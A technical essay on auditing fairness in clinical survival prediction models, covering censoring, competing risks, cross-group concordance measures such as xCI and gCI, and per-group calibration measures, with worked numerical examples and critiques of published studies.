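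Analysts often cap the weights to prevent this. Prince, Bommert and colleagues (2025), in *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights*, limited each patient's weight to 5 in their simulations, and Farahmand and colleagues in effect used a limit of 50. But a cap mostly affects the group that lost the most patients. Capping pair weights at 2 in the example would raise Q's C-index to 0.817 and leave P's at 0.769, bringing back much of the false gap. Using the same earlier truncation time for all groups usually works better. This limits the audit's conclusions about later years, but the data on the smaller group could not have supported conclusions about those years anyway.

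### Calibration and the Brier score

Unequal follow-up also distorts comparisons of predicted and observed risk. Suppose the model's five-year predictions average 40% in both P and Q, which matches the true risk in each group. The clinic records 30 deaths among the 100 patients in Q. Counting the 40 patients who left as survivors gives a mortality of 30%, so the model seems to overpredict. Excluding them gives 50%, so it seems to underpredict. The Kaplan-Meier estimate within Q is 40%, the true risk.

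Pooled weights also fail here. Everyone whose outcome becomes known after year 2 gets a weight of 4/3. Deaths then make up 45% of the total weight in Q and 37% in P, so a model with correct predictions appears to underpredict in Q and overpredict in P.

Zhang and Weiss propose a calibration test that avoids pooling by dividing each group into tenths by predicted risk and computing a Kaplan-Meier estimate in each tenth. Patients at high predicted risk can therefore leave follow-up sooner than others without biasing the result, provided that leaving is unrelated to outcome within each tenth. In a group of 100, however, each estimate is based on only ten patients.

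The Brier score uses the same kind of weights. A model that gives all 200 patients a risk of 40% has a true score of 0.240 in both groups. With pooled weights, the score is 0.251 in Q and 0.234 in P, so the model falsely appears less accurate for Q. Prince and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations where censoring depended on ten patient characteristics. Weights from a Cox model of censoring gave more accurate Brier scores than Kaplan-Meier weights that ignored those characteristics, especially in larger samples.

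### Deaths from other causes

A patient who dies of cancer can no longer have a stroke, so in a study of stroke the cancer death is called a competing event. Many analyses treat competing events as censoring, as Simon and colleagues did with kidney recipients who died before the transplant failed. The usual estimates then assume that these patients would have had the event at the same rate as those still under observation.

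Suppose that nobody in two groups of 100 patients has a stroke in the first year, and that a quarter of those still alive have one in the second. Nobody in the younger group dies of anything else, but 40 patients in the older group die of cancer in the first year. Of the 60 who remain, 15 have a stroke, so the actual two-year risk is 15% of the original 100, compared with 25% in the younger group. If the cancer deaths count as censoring, the Kaplan-Meier estimate is 25% in both groups. A model that predicts 25% for the older patients then looks perfectly calibrated, although it overstates their risk by two thirds, and a model that correctly predicts 15% appears to underestimate it badly.

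The Aalen-Johansen estimator corrects this by counting strokes as a share of the whole group, including those who have died, and gives 15%. Inverse weights can do the same if patients who died of other causes stay in the analysis, counted as never having a stroke. Other patients should be given extra weight only to represent those whose outcome is unknown.

Deaths from other causes also affect ranking. Wolbers and colleagues treat a woman who dies of another cause as never having heart disease, so a woman who does develop it should have a higher predicted risk. Of the 4,144 women in their Rotterdam data, 389 had a coronary event within ten years and 921 died without one. On the validation data, their main model had a ten-year AUC of 79.4% when women with coronary events were compared only with women still event-free at ten years. The AUC fell to 72.4% when the comparison group also included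 women who had died of other causes. Age strongly predicts both outcomes, so they are hard to tell apart. A group with more deaths from other causes may therefore have a lower AUC when those deaths are included, even if the model separates future heart patients from event-free survivors as well as it does in other groups.

The choice of definition depends on the treatment. Wolbers and colleagues prefer the second definition for a treatment that prevents only the event of interest, because someone about to die of another cause would not benefit from the treatment. If the treatment also affects other causes of death, they consider it more relevant to compare patients who have the event with those who have had no event of any kind by that time.

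### Events that never enter the record

All these corrections assume that the data show who left and when, but the data don't show missed diagnoses. If 40 of 100 patients develop diabetes but doctors diagnose only 30, the other ten appear in the data as healthy people with complete follow-up. Nobody is censored, so every weight is 1 and observed risk stays at 30%. A model that correctly predicts 40% seems to overpredict, and recalibrating it to the recorded diagnoses would lower the predicted risk of patients whose illness doctors are missing.

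Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) study this problem for yes/no outcomes in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*. They use "disparate censorship" to mean that testing rates differ between groups and developers label untested patients as free of the disease, as happens with many sepsis models. They show that undertesting one group creates no gap in ranking performance if the groups have the same mix of characteristics and the same risk for given characteristics. Gaps can arise when either condition fails, and Chang and colleagues think it unlikely that both hold in practice.

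Care at other hospitals has a similar effect. *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients* points out that most US record systems do not capture it. Someone who has a stroke at an unconnected hospital may still look event-free at the first one. Access to care influences how often patients move between systems.

*Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) compared health records with survey answers from 134,513 participants in All of Us, a US research program. Among people who said they had high blood pressure, the diagnosis was missing from the records of 47% of those who had delayed care or struggled to afford it and 41% of the others. Diagnoses were missing more often for the first group in 29 of 37 conditions, by a statistically significant margin. Self-reports also contain errors, so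 these figures may overstate how many diagnoses doctors missed.

Zink and colleagues then trained a model to predict new diabetes diagnoses within two years. It identified 66% of recorded cases among people with standard access to care, 58% among those with cost problems and 57% among those who had delayed care. Adding self-reported conditions as predictors raised the share for people with cost problems to 69%. This improved the model's inputs, but the outcomes still came from health records, and Zink and colleagues could not check them. If people with poor access have more undiagnosed diabetes, the share of all cases in that group that the model finds remains unknown. Estimating it would require collecting outcomes the same way for everyone, for example by giving all participants a blood test on a fixed schedule.

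## Ranking patients from different groups against each other

A waiting list puts patients from every group into one order, so the model has to rank a 75-year-old against a 60-year-old as well as against other 75-year-olds. Within-group concordance leaves out comparisons between groups. In the heart-failure cohort, six of the ten comparable pairs match a patient over 70 with one under 70, and neither group's C-index of 1.0 includes them. The model orders five of the six correctly and gives C and D, the sixth pair, the same score, so its concordance on these pairs is 5.5/6, or 0.917.

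### How the pooled C-index combines the groups

The cohort's pooled C-index covers all ten pairs and equals (2 + 2 + 5.5)/10 = 0.95. Averaging the three values, weighted by their shares of the pairs, gives the same result, 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.917 = 0.95.

Wang and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of groups, provided each patient belongs to exactly one. Let N(a, b) be the number of comparable pairs in which the patient with the earlier event belongs to group a and the other patient to group b, and let N be the number of all comparable pairs. The cross-group concordance, xCI(a, b), is the share of the N(a, b) pairs that the model orders correctly. Then

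C = Σ over all a and b of [N(a, b) / N] · xCI(a, b).

The proof is by counting. Every comparable pair falls into exactly one of these sets, so the numbers of correctly ordered pairs in the sets add up to the total number of correctly ordered pairs. When a and b are the same group, xCI is the within-group concordance.

xCI depends on the order of the two groups. In the cohort, the older patient had the event first in all six mixed pairs, so these pairs all belong to xCI(older, younger). By the time D died, nobody over 70 was still under observation, so xCI(younger, older) has no pairs and is undefined.

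The formula shows that a small group has little effect on the pooled value. Suppose 10% of patients belong to a small group, and events and follow-up are alike in both groups. Then 1% of pairs are within the small group, 81% are within the large group, and 18% are mixed. If concordance is 0.55 within the small group and 0.80 in all other pairs, the pooled C-index is 0.01 × 0.55 + 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.7975. This rounds to 0.80, the value for a model with a concordance of 0.80 in all pairs. Even if the model ranked every pair within the small group in the wrong order, the pooled value would be 0.792.

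The weights also depend on which group tends to have events first. Wang and colleagues point out that if group a lives much longer than group b, members of a have the event first in few of the mixed pairs, and a model can rank those pairs badly while keeping a good pooled C-index. For example, if the two groups are equally large and members of a have the event first in a fifth of the mixed pairs, those pairs make up 10% of all pairs. Lowering their concordance from 0.80 to 0.40 would reduce the pooled C-index by only 0.04.

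### Measures that include mixed pairs

Wang and colleagues suggest comparing xCI(a, b) with xCI(b, a). A large difference means the model ranks pairs correctly more often when the higher-risk patient is from one group than when that patient is from the other. With k groups there are k² values, or 16 for four groups, so they also suggest reporting the smallest.

*A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, a second paper from Wang, Hong and colleagues, published in August 2026, gives each group a single number. This group-level concordance, or gCI, is the concordance over all comparable pairs with at least one patient from the group. It pools these pairs regardless of which patient had the event first, so a high xCI in one direction can offset a low one in the other.

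Concordance imparity, the older measure, is the largest gap between groups in a "concordance fraction". In the algorithm that Zhang and Weiss give, the program takes the patients one at a time and compares each with everyone else in the data. Each comparable pair counts toward the group of the patient whose turn it is. A mixed pair therefore counts once for each group, while a pair from the same group comes up twice. If a group has W comparable pairs within it and X mixed pairs, of which the model orders W* and X* correctly, then

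concordance fraction = (2W* + X*) / (2W + X).

The table applies these measures to a version of the 10% example with 10,000 comparable pairs. The model correctly orders 55% of the 100 pairs within the small group and 80% of the 8,100 pairs within the large group. In half of the 1,800 mixed pairs, the patient from the small group has the event first, and the model orders 60% of these pairs correctly. It orders 90% of the other half correctly.

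| Measure | Pairs that count for a group | Small group | Large group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-group concordance | both patients in the group | 0.550 | 0.800 | 0.250 |
| xCI | earlier event in the group, later one outside it | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.300 |
| gCI | at least one patient in the group | 0.739 | 0.791 | 0.051 |
| Concordance fraction | as for gCI, but pairs within the group count twice | 0.730 | 0.795 | 0.065 |
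| Mixed pairs only | exactly one patient in the group | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 |

The same predictions produce gaps from 0 to 0.30. The last row can never show a gap between two groups, because both have the same mixed pairs. These shared pairs also reduce the gaps in gCI and the concordance fraction. They make up 95% of the small group's pairs in gCI and 90% of its count in the concordance fraction.

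### One name for several calculations

Not all later papers calculate concordance imparity as Zhang and Weiss do. *Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis* (2022) repeats their count step by step, and Hu and Chen call the underlying quantity only "similar to" the C-index. Wang and colleagues, however, say imparity shows whether a model separates risk equally well within each group. That description fits within-group concordance but not the algorithm.

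Thrasher, Kotlowski and colleagues (2026) compute a within-group version in *Investigating Trustworthiness of Nonparametric Deep Survival Models for Alzheimer's Disease Progression Analysis*. They split the data by sex, race or education, calculate a C-index within each group, and take the largest difference between groups. They call the result "concordance impurity" and attribute the original measure to Zhang and Weiss. They also replace risk scores with predicted survival probabilities, because their neural networks predict whole survival curves. In the table's example, the within-group version would give 0.250 and the original 0.065.

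*Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* (Do, Ranganath and colleagues, 2026) reports a "cross-group C-index" for each racial group among 418,968 men who had surgery for prostate cancer. The paper describes the index as including pairs with at least one member of the group, which would make it the same as gCI, but the formula includes only mixed pairs. The choice between within-group and mixed pairs affects which group looks worst. In the baseline model, Asian patients had the lowest within-group concordance of the five groups (0.667) but the second-highest cross-group value (0.696).

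Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction models*, keep the original definition and explain how it differs from a subgroup C-index. They tested their own model and PREVENT, a set of American Heart Association equations for predicting cardiovascular disease, on 4,759 US patients with type 2 diabetes.

Together, the groups' concordance fractions count every pair exactly twice, so the pooled C-index is a weighted average of the fractions and must lie between the lowest and the highest. For Yang and colleagues' own model, the pooled value of 0.812 lies between the fractions for men (0.808) and women (0.813). PREVENT has fractions of 0.574 and 0.554 but a pooled C-index of 0.485. The 2.6% of patients in neither sex category could not lower the average that far even if the model ordered all their pairs wrongly. PREVENT's fractions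 and its pooled C-index must therefore come from different scores, patients or ways of counting, and the paper's comparison of the two models' fairness is unreliable until someone explains the discrepancy.

### Predicting death with and without sex

Wang and colleagues first tried xCI on the blood-protein data that Keya and colleagues had used. The data come from residents of Olmsted County, Minnesota, aged 50 or over, and include measurements of two proteins, the kappa and lambda free light chains. Wang and colleagues fitted Cox models to predict death and calculated xCI by sex, estimating censoring weights separately for men and women.

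| Cox model | Both men | Both women | Man dies first | Woman dies first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With sex | 0.598 | 0.668 | 0.805 | 0.426 |
| Without sex | 0.601 | 0.669 | 0.641 | 0.628 |
| Without sex, altered data | 0.596 | 0.666 | 0.775 | 0.465 |

When a man and a woman are compared, the model with sex as a predictor ranks them correctly 80% of the time if the man dies first, but only 43% of the time if the woman does. Within-group concordance does not reveal this gap and is higher for women. Wang and colleagues conclude that women would be at a disadvantage if a clinic used the model to distribute preventive care.

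Leaving sex out nearly closes the gap. It hardly changes the within-group values, because sex adds the same amount to every woman's score. But omitting sex does not guarantee a small gap. In the altered data, Wang and colleagues raised every woman's kappa value by 1 and lowered every woman's lambda value by 1. The two proteins then carried information about sex, and the gap returned to 0.31 even though the model omitted sex.

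The gap is probably this large partly because the model is weak. Keya and colleagues' ordinary Cox model had a C-index of 0.80 on these data, far above the within-group values here. Wang and colleagues do not list their predictors, but given the low values, a strong one, perhaps age, seems to have been missing. When the other predictors separate patients poorly, the sex term determines the ranking in more comparisons between men and women, and the difference between the two cross-group values grows.

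### Predicting stroke in Black and White participants

The second test used data from three long-running US heart studies (the Framingham Offspring Cohort, MESA and ARIC). Wang and colleagues trained three models to predict stroke within ten years and compared Black and White participants.

For the Cox model, concordance was 0.718 among Black participants and 0.754 among White participants. In mixed pairs, it was 0.835 when the Black participant had the earlier stroke and 0.622 when the White participant did. A random survival forest, which averages many decision trees, gave similar results. An accelerated failure time model, which predicts survival time directly, had values of 0.655, 0.669, 0.746 and 0.570, in the same order.

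The accelerated failure time model had the smallest gaps, both within groups (0.014) and across them (0.176). But it also ranked patients least accurately on all four kinds of pairs, so choosing a model by the size of its gaps would select the worst of the three. Comparing each model's lowest xCI is a better way to choose here, because it favors the Cox model, whose lowest value is 0.622.

### PREVENT in Truveta's health records

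Wang and colleagues also tested PREVENT on records from Truveta, a company that pools data from US health systems. PREVENT has separate equations for men and women and does not use race. The first evaluation, with about 20,000 patients, compared men and women. In the table, the "earlier" patient is the one who had the event first.

| Predicted event | Earlier man, later man | Earlier woman, later man | Earlier man, later woman | Earlier woman, later woman |
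|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cardiovascular disease | 0.745 | 0.755 | 0.815 | 0.825 |
| Disease from clogged arteries | 0.698 | 0.700 | 0.792 | 0.801 |
| Heart failure | 0.823 | 0.823 | 0.862 | 0.861 |

Wang and colleagues compare the two middle columns. For disease from clogged arteries, the model ranks a man and a woman correctly 79% of the time when the man has the earlier event and 70% when the woman does. They warn that women could wrongly be ranked behind men for preventive care, though they consider the overall cross-group disparity modest.

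The full table suggests a different explanation. Concordance depends almost entirely on the sex of the later patient. A woman with an early event ranks ahead of a later man 70.0% of the time, and a man with an early event does so 69.8% of the time. Against later women, the figures are 80.1% and 79.2%. The middle columns differ because men who stay healthy are harder to rank below people who fall ill, probably because more of these men have high predicted risks.

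The same comparison gives a different result in the first two data sets. The Cox model correctly ranks Black participants with early strokes above White participants with later strokes 83% of the time, compared with 75% for White participants with early strokes. In the free-light-chain data, the model that includes sex correctly ranks men who die early more often than women who die early, whether they are compared with men or women who live longer. These models do raise one group's scores relative to the other's, but that could be an error or a correct reflection of higher risk.

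The August paper evaluated PREVENT's ten-year predictions of disease from clogged arteries in 166,088 Truveta patients. Mean follow-up was 7.1 years, and 1.8% of patients had the event. Within-group concordance was 0.683 for patients with public insurance and 0.787 for those with private insurance, a gap of 0.104. Their gCI values were 0.630 and 0.816, a gap of 0.186. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparisons across groups exposed a much larger disparity.

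They also treated the outcome as yes or no and calculated the gAUC, the same kind of measure for pairs of one patient who had the event and one who did not. The gAUC contradicts the gCI for every group with a full set of reported values.

| Group | Within-group C-index | gCI | Within-group AUC | gAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
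| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |

Wherever gCI is below the within-group value, gAUC is above it, and vice versa. The model performs better for Asian patients than for Black or White patients when measured by gCI, but worse when measured by gAUC. It seems to perform badly for patients with public insurance by one measure and well by the other.

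The two measures should nearly agree, because events are so rare that about 99% of the pairs in the C-index also match a patient who had the event with one who had none on record. The within-group columns differ by at most 0.016. Wang and colleagues call the gAUC pattern "related but not identical" and do not explain the reversals. The cause could be an error in one of the calculations, or it could be unequal follow-up, because the C-index drops pairs in which the event-free patient left before the other's event, changing the mix of pairs. Until someone finds the cause, neither column supports a conclusion about which groups PREVENT serves worst.

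### A correct model with unequal cross-group values

The two cross-group values can differ even when the model is correct. Suppose the hazard multipliers in the heart-failure cohort are exactly right, with 4, 2 and 2 for the older patients and 2, 1 and 1 for the younger. With complete follow-up, patient i dies before patient j with probability hᵢ / (hᵢ + hⱼ). Across the nine possible mixed pairs, the expected concordance is therefore 0.92 when the older patient dies first and 0.16 when the younger one does. The model never scores a younger patient above an older one, so when the younger patient dies first, credit comes only from ties.

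The groups need not be so far apart. Wang and colleagues study a model in which the logarithm of survival time is

log T = β₀ + 0.8 · G + Z + ε.

G is 1 in the longer-lived group and 0 in the other. Z is a characteristic included in the model's inputs, and ε is random noise. Z and ε each have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the same distribution in the two groups. If all the model's coefficients are exactly right, its concordance within each group is 0.75.

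For a mixed pair, the difference in log survival time has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1, so the patient from the longer-lived group dies first in 21.2% of mixed pairs. The model predicts this order in only 12.9% of them, because its predicted difference leaves out the noise and so varies less. It correctly predicts this order in 8.7% of mixed pairs, so concordance is 8.7/21.2, or 0.41, when the patient from the longer-lived group dies first. When the patient from the shorter-lived group dies first, concordance is 74.6/78.8, or 0.95.

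This gap of 0.54 is larger than any in the real data, yet the model contains no error. When a patient from the longer-lived group dies first, the cause is often noise that no model could predict.

The formula that Wang and colleagues print for this case does not give these values because it contains two errors. First, their risk score is the predicted log survival time, so a higher score means a longer life, but the formula counts a pair as correct when the patient who died first has the higher score. It therefore returns one minus the concordance, or about 0.25 within each group. Second, two signs in the variance terms are swapped, which makes one variance negative with the settings above. With both errors corrected, the formula gives 0.75 within groups and 0.42 and 0.94 across them. The small remaining differences arise because it treats a skewed distribution as normal. The errors do not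 seem to affect the results on patient data, where the within-group values are all well above 0.5.

To make the two cross-group values equal, the model would have to deliberately understate the group difference, using about 0.28 instead of 0.80. Both values would then be about 0.77, and the share of all mixed pairs in the right order would fall from 83% to 77%. If two patients from different groups had the same score, the one from the longer-lived group would have a median survival 68% longer. Ignoring the group altogether would reverse the gap, with a concordance of 0.89 when the patient from the longer-lived group dies first and 0.61 when the other does. Only 67% of mixed pairs would then be in the right order.

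Wang and colleagues recognize part of this trade-off. They note that raising one group's predicted risk improves the ranking in one direction and necessarily worsens it in the other, while concordance within each group stays the same.

### When care is scarce

They base their case for xCI on rationing, where the order of patients decides who gets care first. They accept that comparisons across groups matter less when everyone eligible can be treated, and that calibration or errors at the treatment threshold may then matter more.

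This is a good reason to examine mixed pairs, but it does not show that the two cross-group values should be equal. In the log-normal example, the correct model best suits a clinic that wants to treat the patients who will need care soonest, because it puts the most pairs in the right order. Equalizing the values would move some lower-risk patients ahead of higher-risk ones. But when the patient from the longer-lived group dies first, the correct model ranks that patient behind the other one 59% of the time. Someone who thinks equal need should bring equal priority, as separation requires, could accept a less accurate ranking to reduce that figure.

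Which group benefits from a correct ranking also depends on the treatment. In Wang and colleagues' example, a model selects patients for colonoscopy, and correctly ranking a patient from group a ahead of one from group b helps the first get the procedure and spares the second an unnecessary one. They therefore suggest measuring a group's benefit as a weighted sum of both cross-group values, but the weights cannot be determined from the data because choosing them is an ethical judgment.

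Two further checks would help separate a mistaken group difference from a real one. One is to compare predictions with observed risks in each group. If they match in both, the model has not exaggerated the difference between the groups. The other, for a Cox model, is to calculate the cross-group values expected if the model were correct, as in the heart-failure example, and compare them with the observed values. Wang and colleagues report neither check for the free-light-chain and stroke models, so the gaps of 0.38 and 0.21 could come from biased predictions, real differences in risk or both. Neither check can detect outcomes distorted by unequal access to care.

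Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, advise against using concordance imparity and the yes/no counterpart of xCI. They find that such measures lack a clear motivation, sufficient detail on how to compute them, or thorough clinical validation. Their literature search ended before the 2026 papers on xCI and gCI appeared, but the objections largely apply to those measures too. xCI is precisely defined, but nobody has established how large a gap a fair model should have, and the conflict between gCI and gAUC remains unexplained. For now, it is safest to use cross-group values descriptively, reporting all of them with the number of pairs behind each to show which comparisons the pooled C-index hides.

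## Calibration within each group

Many treatment decisions depend on whether a patient's predicted risk exceeds a fixed percentage, so the predicted risk itself has to be accurate. Calibration errors in opposite directions can cancel out when researchers combine groups, so each group needs its own check.

### Observed and expected events

The simplest measure is the O/E ratio, the number of observed events divided by the number the model predicted. A ratio above 1 means the model underpredicted risk. Suppose groups R and S each have 1,000 patients and a true ten-year risk of 10%, but the model's predictions average 14% in R and 6% in S.

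| Patients | Observed events | Expected events | O/E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group R | 100 | 140 | 0.71 |
| Group S | 100 | 60 | 1.67 |
| Both groups | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |

The pooled ratio is perfect even though the model is badly miscalibrated in both groups. The pooled ratio is the average of the two groups' ratios, weighted by expected events, so overprediction in one group can offset underprediction in the other.

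Suppose every prediction is 1.4 times the true risk in group R and 0.6 times the true risk in group S. Patients within each group are still ranked correctly, so within-group concordance does not reveal these errors. However, the model can rank patients from different groups in the wrong order. A patient in S with a true risk of 20% gets a prediction of 12% and ranks below a patient in R with a true risk of 10%, who gets a prediction of 14%.

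When some patients leave early or die of other causes, the observed risk should come from the Kaplan-Meier or Aalen-Johansen estimate within each group.

### The calibration slope

Errors can also cancel inside a group. If a model overpredicts for high-risk members and underpredicts for low-risk members by the same total, the O/E ratio is still 1. The calibration slope detects this pattern. It is β in the line

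ln(−ln(1 − observed risk)) = α + β · ln(−ln(1 − predicted risk)).

The expression −ln(1 − risk) is the cumulative hazard, meaning the hazard added up from the start of follow-up to the chosen time. In a well-calibrated model, α is 0 and β is 1, as *Tutorial on survival modeling with applications to omics data* (2023) explains. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

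If a model understates everyone's cumulative hazard by the same factor, α changes but the slope does not. A group can therefore have a slope of exactly 1 even though the model underestimates the risk of every member.

### Calibration curves and censored patients

A straight line can also miss an error confined to the middle of the risk range. A calibration curve shows such errors by plotting observed risk against predicted risk across the whole range. Analysts often draw it by splitting patients into tenths of predicted risk and computing a Kaplan-Meier estimate in each. Riley, Collins and colleagues object in *Minimum sample size calculations for external validation of a clinical prediction model* that the number of bins and their boundaries are arbitrary. They prefer a smooth curve fitted to data from individual patients.

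That requires an outcome for every patient, including those who left. Riley and colleagues use pseudo-observations, which measure how much each patient contributes to the Kaplan-Meier estimate. For patient i out of n, the pseudo-observation at time t is

n · F(t) − (n − 1) · F₋ᵢ(t),

where F(t) is the Kaplan-Meier risk by time t among all n patients and F₋ᵢ(t) is the same estimate without patient i.

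In the six-patient heart-failure cohort, the estimated five-year risk of death is 58.3%. Without patient B, who moved away at year 2, it is 60%. B's pseudo-observation is therefore 6 × 0.583 − 5 × 0.60 = 0.5, so B counts as half a death. The other values are 1 for A, 1.17 each for C and D, and −0.17 each for E and F. Individual values below 0 or above 1 are acceptable because the curve uses only averages. These six values average 58.3%, the same as the cohort estimate.

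B's value depends on which patients the calculation includes. Among the over-70s alone, it is 1 instead of 0.5, because C was the only patient over 70 still under observation after B left, and C died. According to Riley and colleagues, pseudo-observations give unbiased results if censoring does not depend on the patients' characteristics. When one group leaves follow-up sooner than another, computing them within each group is safer. Three patients are too few for this, and even a large group may not be enough. In one example, Riley and colleagues needed about 14,250 people to estimate the slope to within 0.1.

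An alternative to pseudo-observations is to fit a Cox model whose only predictor is the predicted risk, transformed as in the slope equation, and to allow a nonlinear relationship. The Cox model accounts for censored patients and estimates the actual risk at each level of predicted risk. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) uses this method for its calibration curves, but fits the Cox model to calculated counterfactual survival times, which describe what would have happened under a different course of treatment. An ordinary audit would use the recorded follow-up times.

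### The integrated calibration index

The integrated calibration index, or ICI, summarizes the curve in one number. It is the average distance between patients' predicted risks and the observed risks on the curve, ignoring the sign. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) writes it as

ICI(t) = E[|x − x_c|],

where x is a patient's predicted risk by time t and x_c is the corresponding value on the curve. Two related measures, E50 and E90, are the median and the 90th percentile of these distances. E90 is useful when a model is accurate for most of a group but far off for a few members.

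The table shows how the measures respond to four faults. In each case, the model predicts 5% for a third of the group, 10% for another third and 20% for the rest.

| Fault | True risk where the model predicts 5%, 10% and 20% | O/E ratio | Slope | ICI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions too low throughout | 7.4%, 14.6%, 28.4% | 1.44 | 1.0 | 0.052 |
| Predictions too extreme | 8%, 11%, 16% | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.027 |
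| Errors that change direction twice | 6%, 8%, 21% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.013 |
| Errors among patients with the same prediction | 5%, 10%, 20% on average | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0 |

A model can have a perfect calibration curve even if every individual prediction is wrong. Suppose that at each level of predicted risk, half the patients have a true risk half as high as predicted and the other half have a true risk one and a half times as high. The errors cancel out, so the average risk at each level matches the prediction. Checking calibration separately for each sex will reveal the errors if the two halves are women and men, but not if they differ in some characteristic that nobody examined.

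Strong calibration, as the benchmarking framework defines it, rules this out by requiring the predicted risk to be correct for every combination of characteristics. Researchers can test strong calibration directly only in simulations, where they know each patient's true risk. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a simulation study, reports the average error for individuals separately from the ICI.

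The ICI also has a weakness in fairness audits because it ignores the direction of errors. It is 0.04 in both groups R and S, although the model overstates risk in one and understates it in the other. An audit that compared only the ICI would find no gap between them. Auditors need the O/E ratio or the calibration curve to see the direction.

Small differences in the ICI between groups are weak evidence that calibration differs. In the simulation study, the index was slightly above zero even for a model that gave every patient's true risk, because the smoothed curve did not match the true relationship exactly. In real data, chance also moves the estimated curve away from the diagonal, especially in small groups. A small group will therefore tend to have a higher ICI even if the model is equally well calibrated for every group.

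A calibration curve for the whole population cannot replace separate curves for each group, because it can hide errors within groups. If a model predicts 10% for everyone in two equally large groups whose true risks are 14% and 6%, the pooled curve shows perfect calibration and the pooled integrated calibration index (ICI) is zero.

### Checking the whole survival curve

The measures so far assess predictions at a single time. D-calibration (distributional calibration) assesses the whole predicted survival curve. *Gene Expression based Survival Prediction for Cancer Patients* (2019) explains that half of patients should die before their own predicted median survival time. Likewise, a tenth of patients should die before their predicted survival probability falls to 90%, another tenth while it falls from 90% to 80%, and so on. A statistical test checks whether deaths are spread evenly over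 these ten intervals.

Applied within each group, the test can detect predicted survival times that are generally too long or too short, without requiring a choice of time horizon. It provides little information about the accuracy of predictions for individual patients. A model that gives every member of a group that group's Kaplan-Meier curve will pass, and a model whose errors for different patients offset one another may also pass.

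The D-calibration test can also be too weak to detect serious faults. *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026), an audit of cancer survival models, tested shuffled predictions as a control, and they passed with a p-value of 0.80. The audited models produced curves with only four or five distinct probabilities, which are too coarse for a test designed for continuous curves, and the audit left D-calibration out.

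Kaplan-Meier calibration compares the average predicted survival curve with the observed Kaplan-Meier curve. *In-Training Multicalibrated Survival Analysis for Healthcare via Constrained Optimization* (2025) plots the two curves together as a visual check. In its data on eye complications, the average curves from models trained to be calibrated across many subgroups nearly matched the observed curve, while those from the comparison models clearly differed.

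Thrasher and colleagues turn the comparison into a number, KM-Cal, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. KM-Cal can detect an error at two years that has disappeared by five. But like the O/E ratio, it compares only averages, so it misses errors that cancel within the group. It also doesn't show whether the predictions were too high or too low.

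Riley and colleagues doubt the value of averaging calibration over the whole follow-up period, because doctors and patients usually want to know the risk by a particular time. This is a good reason to use a calibration curve at ten years for a ten-year cardiovascular score. Whole-curve measures make more sense when the decision depends on the entire course of survival, as in the omics tutorial's example of survival after a liver transplant.

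### How miscalibration shifts treatment thresholds

Suppose doctors offer a drug to everyone with a predicted risk of at least 7.5%. In group S, predicted risk is 0.6 times true risk, so a patient reaches the threshold only when the true risk is 7.5 / 0.6 = 12.5%. In group R, predicted risk is 1.4 times true risk, so a true risk of 5.4% is enough. Patients in S with true risks between 7.5% and 12.5% miss a treatment they should receive, while patients in R with true risks between 5.4% and 7.5% take a drug whose side effects may outweigh its benefit.

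Foryciarz, Pfohl and colleagues, in *Evaluating algorithmic fairness in the presence of clinical guidelines*, call the true risk at which treatment begins the "implied threshold". They studied the US guideline of 2019, which recommended considering statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, for people whose ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke was above 7.5%. Above 20%, it recommended considering high-intensity treatment. For each threshold t and group a, they calculated the threshold calibration error,

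TCE = t − gₐ(t),

where gₐ(t) is the observed risk among members of the group with a predicted risk of t. A negative value means that the model underestimates risk at the threshold.

One study combined data on 25,619 people from six US heart studies and compared four groups defined by race and sex. One of the models was a revised version of the Pooled Cohort Equations, the guideline's risk equations. At the 7.5% threshold, its overall error was 0.0 percentage points because errors in different groups cancelled out, but the standard deviation of the error across the four groups was 1.8 points. At the 20% threshold, the standard deviation was 5.3 points.

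Foryciarz and colleagues also fitted a new model, which had an overall error of 1.2 points at 7.5%. Its errors varied less across groups, with standard deviations of 0.4 points at 7.5% and 1.6 points at 20%. The researchers then tried two ways of making the model fairer.

The first approach was to recalibrate the model separately for each group. At the 7.5% threshold, this reduced the overall error to −0.1 points and brought every group closer to the intended threshold. At the 20% threshold, the groups differed more after recalibration, and the standard deviation rose to 3.8 points. Among Black men, the error went from an overestimate of 3.3 points to an underestimate of 7.1 points, though both confidence intervals included zero. Foryciarz and colleagues suggest that the recalibration sample, about 2,560 people across all four groups, was too small and had few people at high predicted risk.

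The other approach was to train the model for equalized odds, a form of separation that requires equal rates of false positives and false negatives in every group. The standard deviation of the false positive rate across groups at 7.5% fell from 9.4 to 5.4 points, but the overall calibration error grew to 3.3 points at 7.5% and −23.6 points at 20%. People with a predicted risk of 20% therefore had an observed risk of nearly 44%. The AUC did not reflect this error, falling only from 0.827 to 0.822. A doctor who relied on the model to decide on intensive treatment would have started it far too late.

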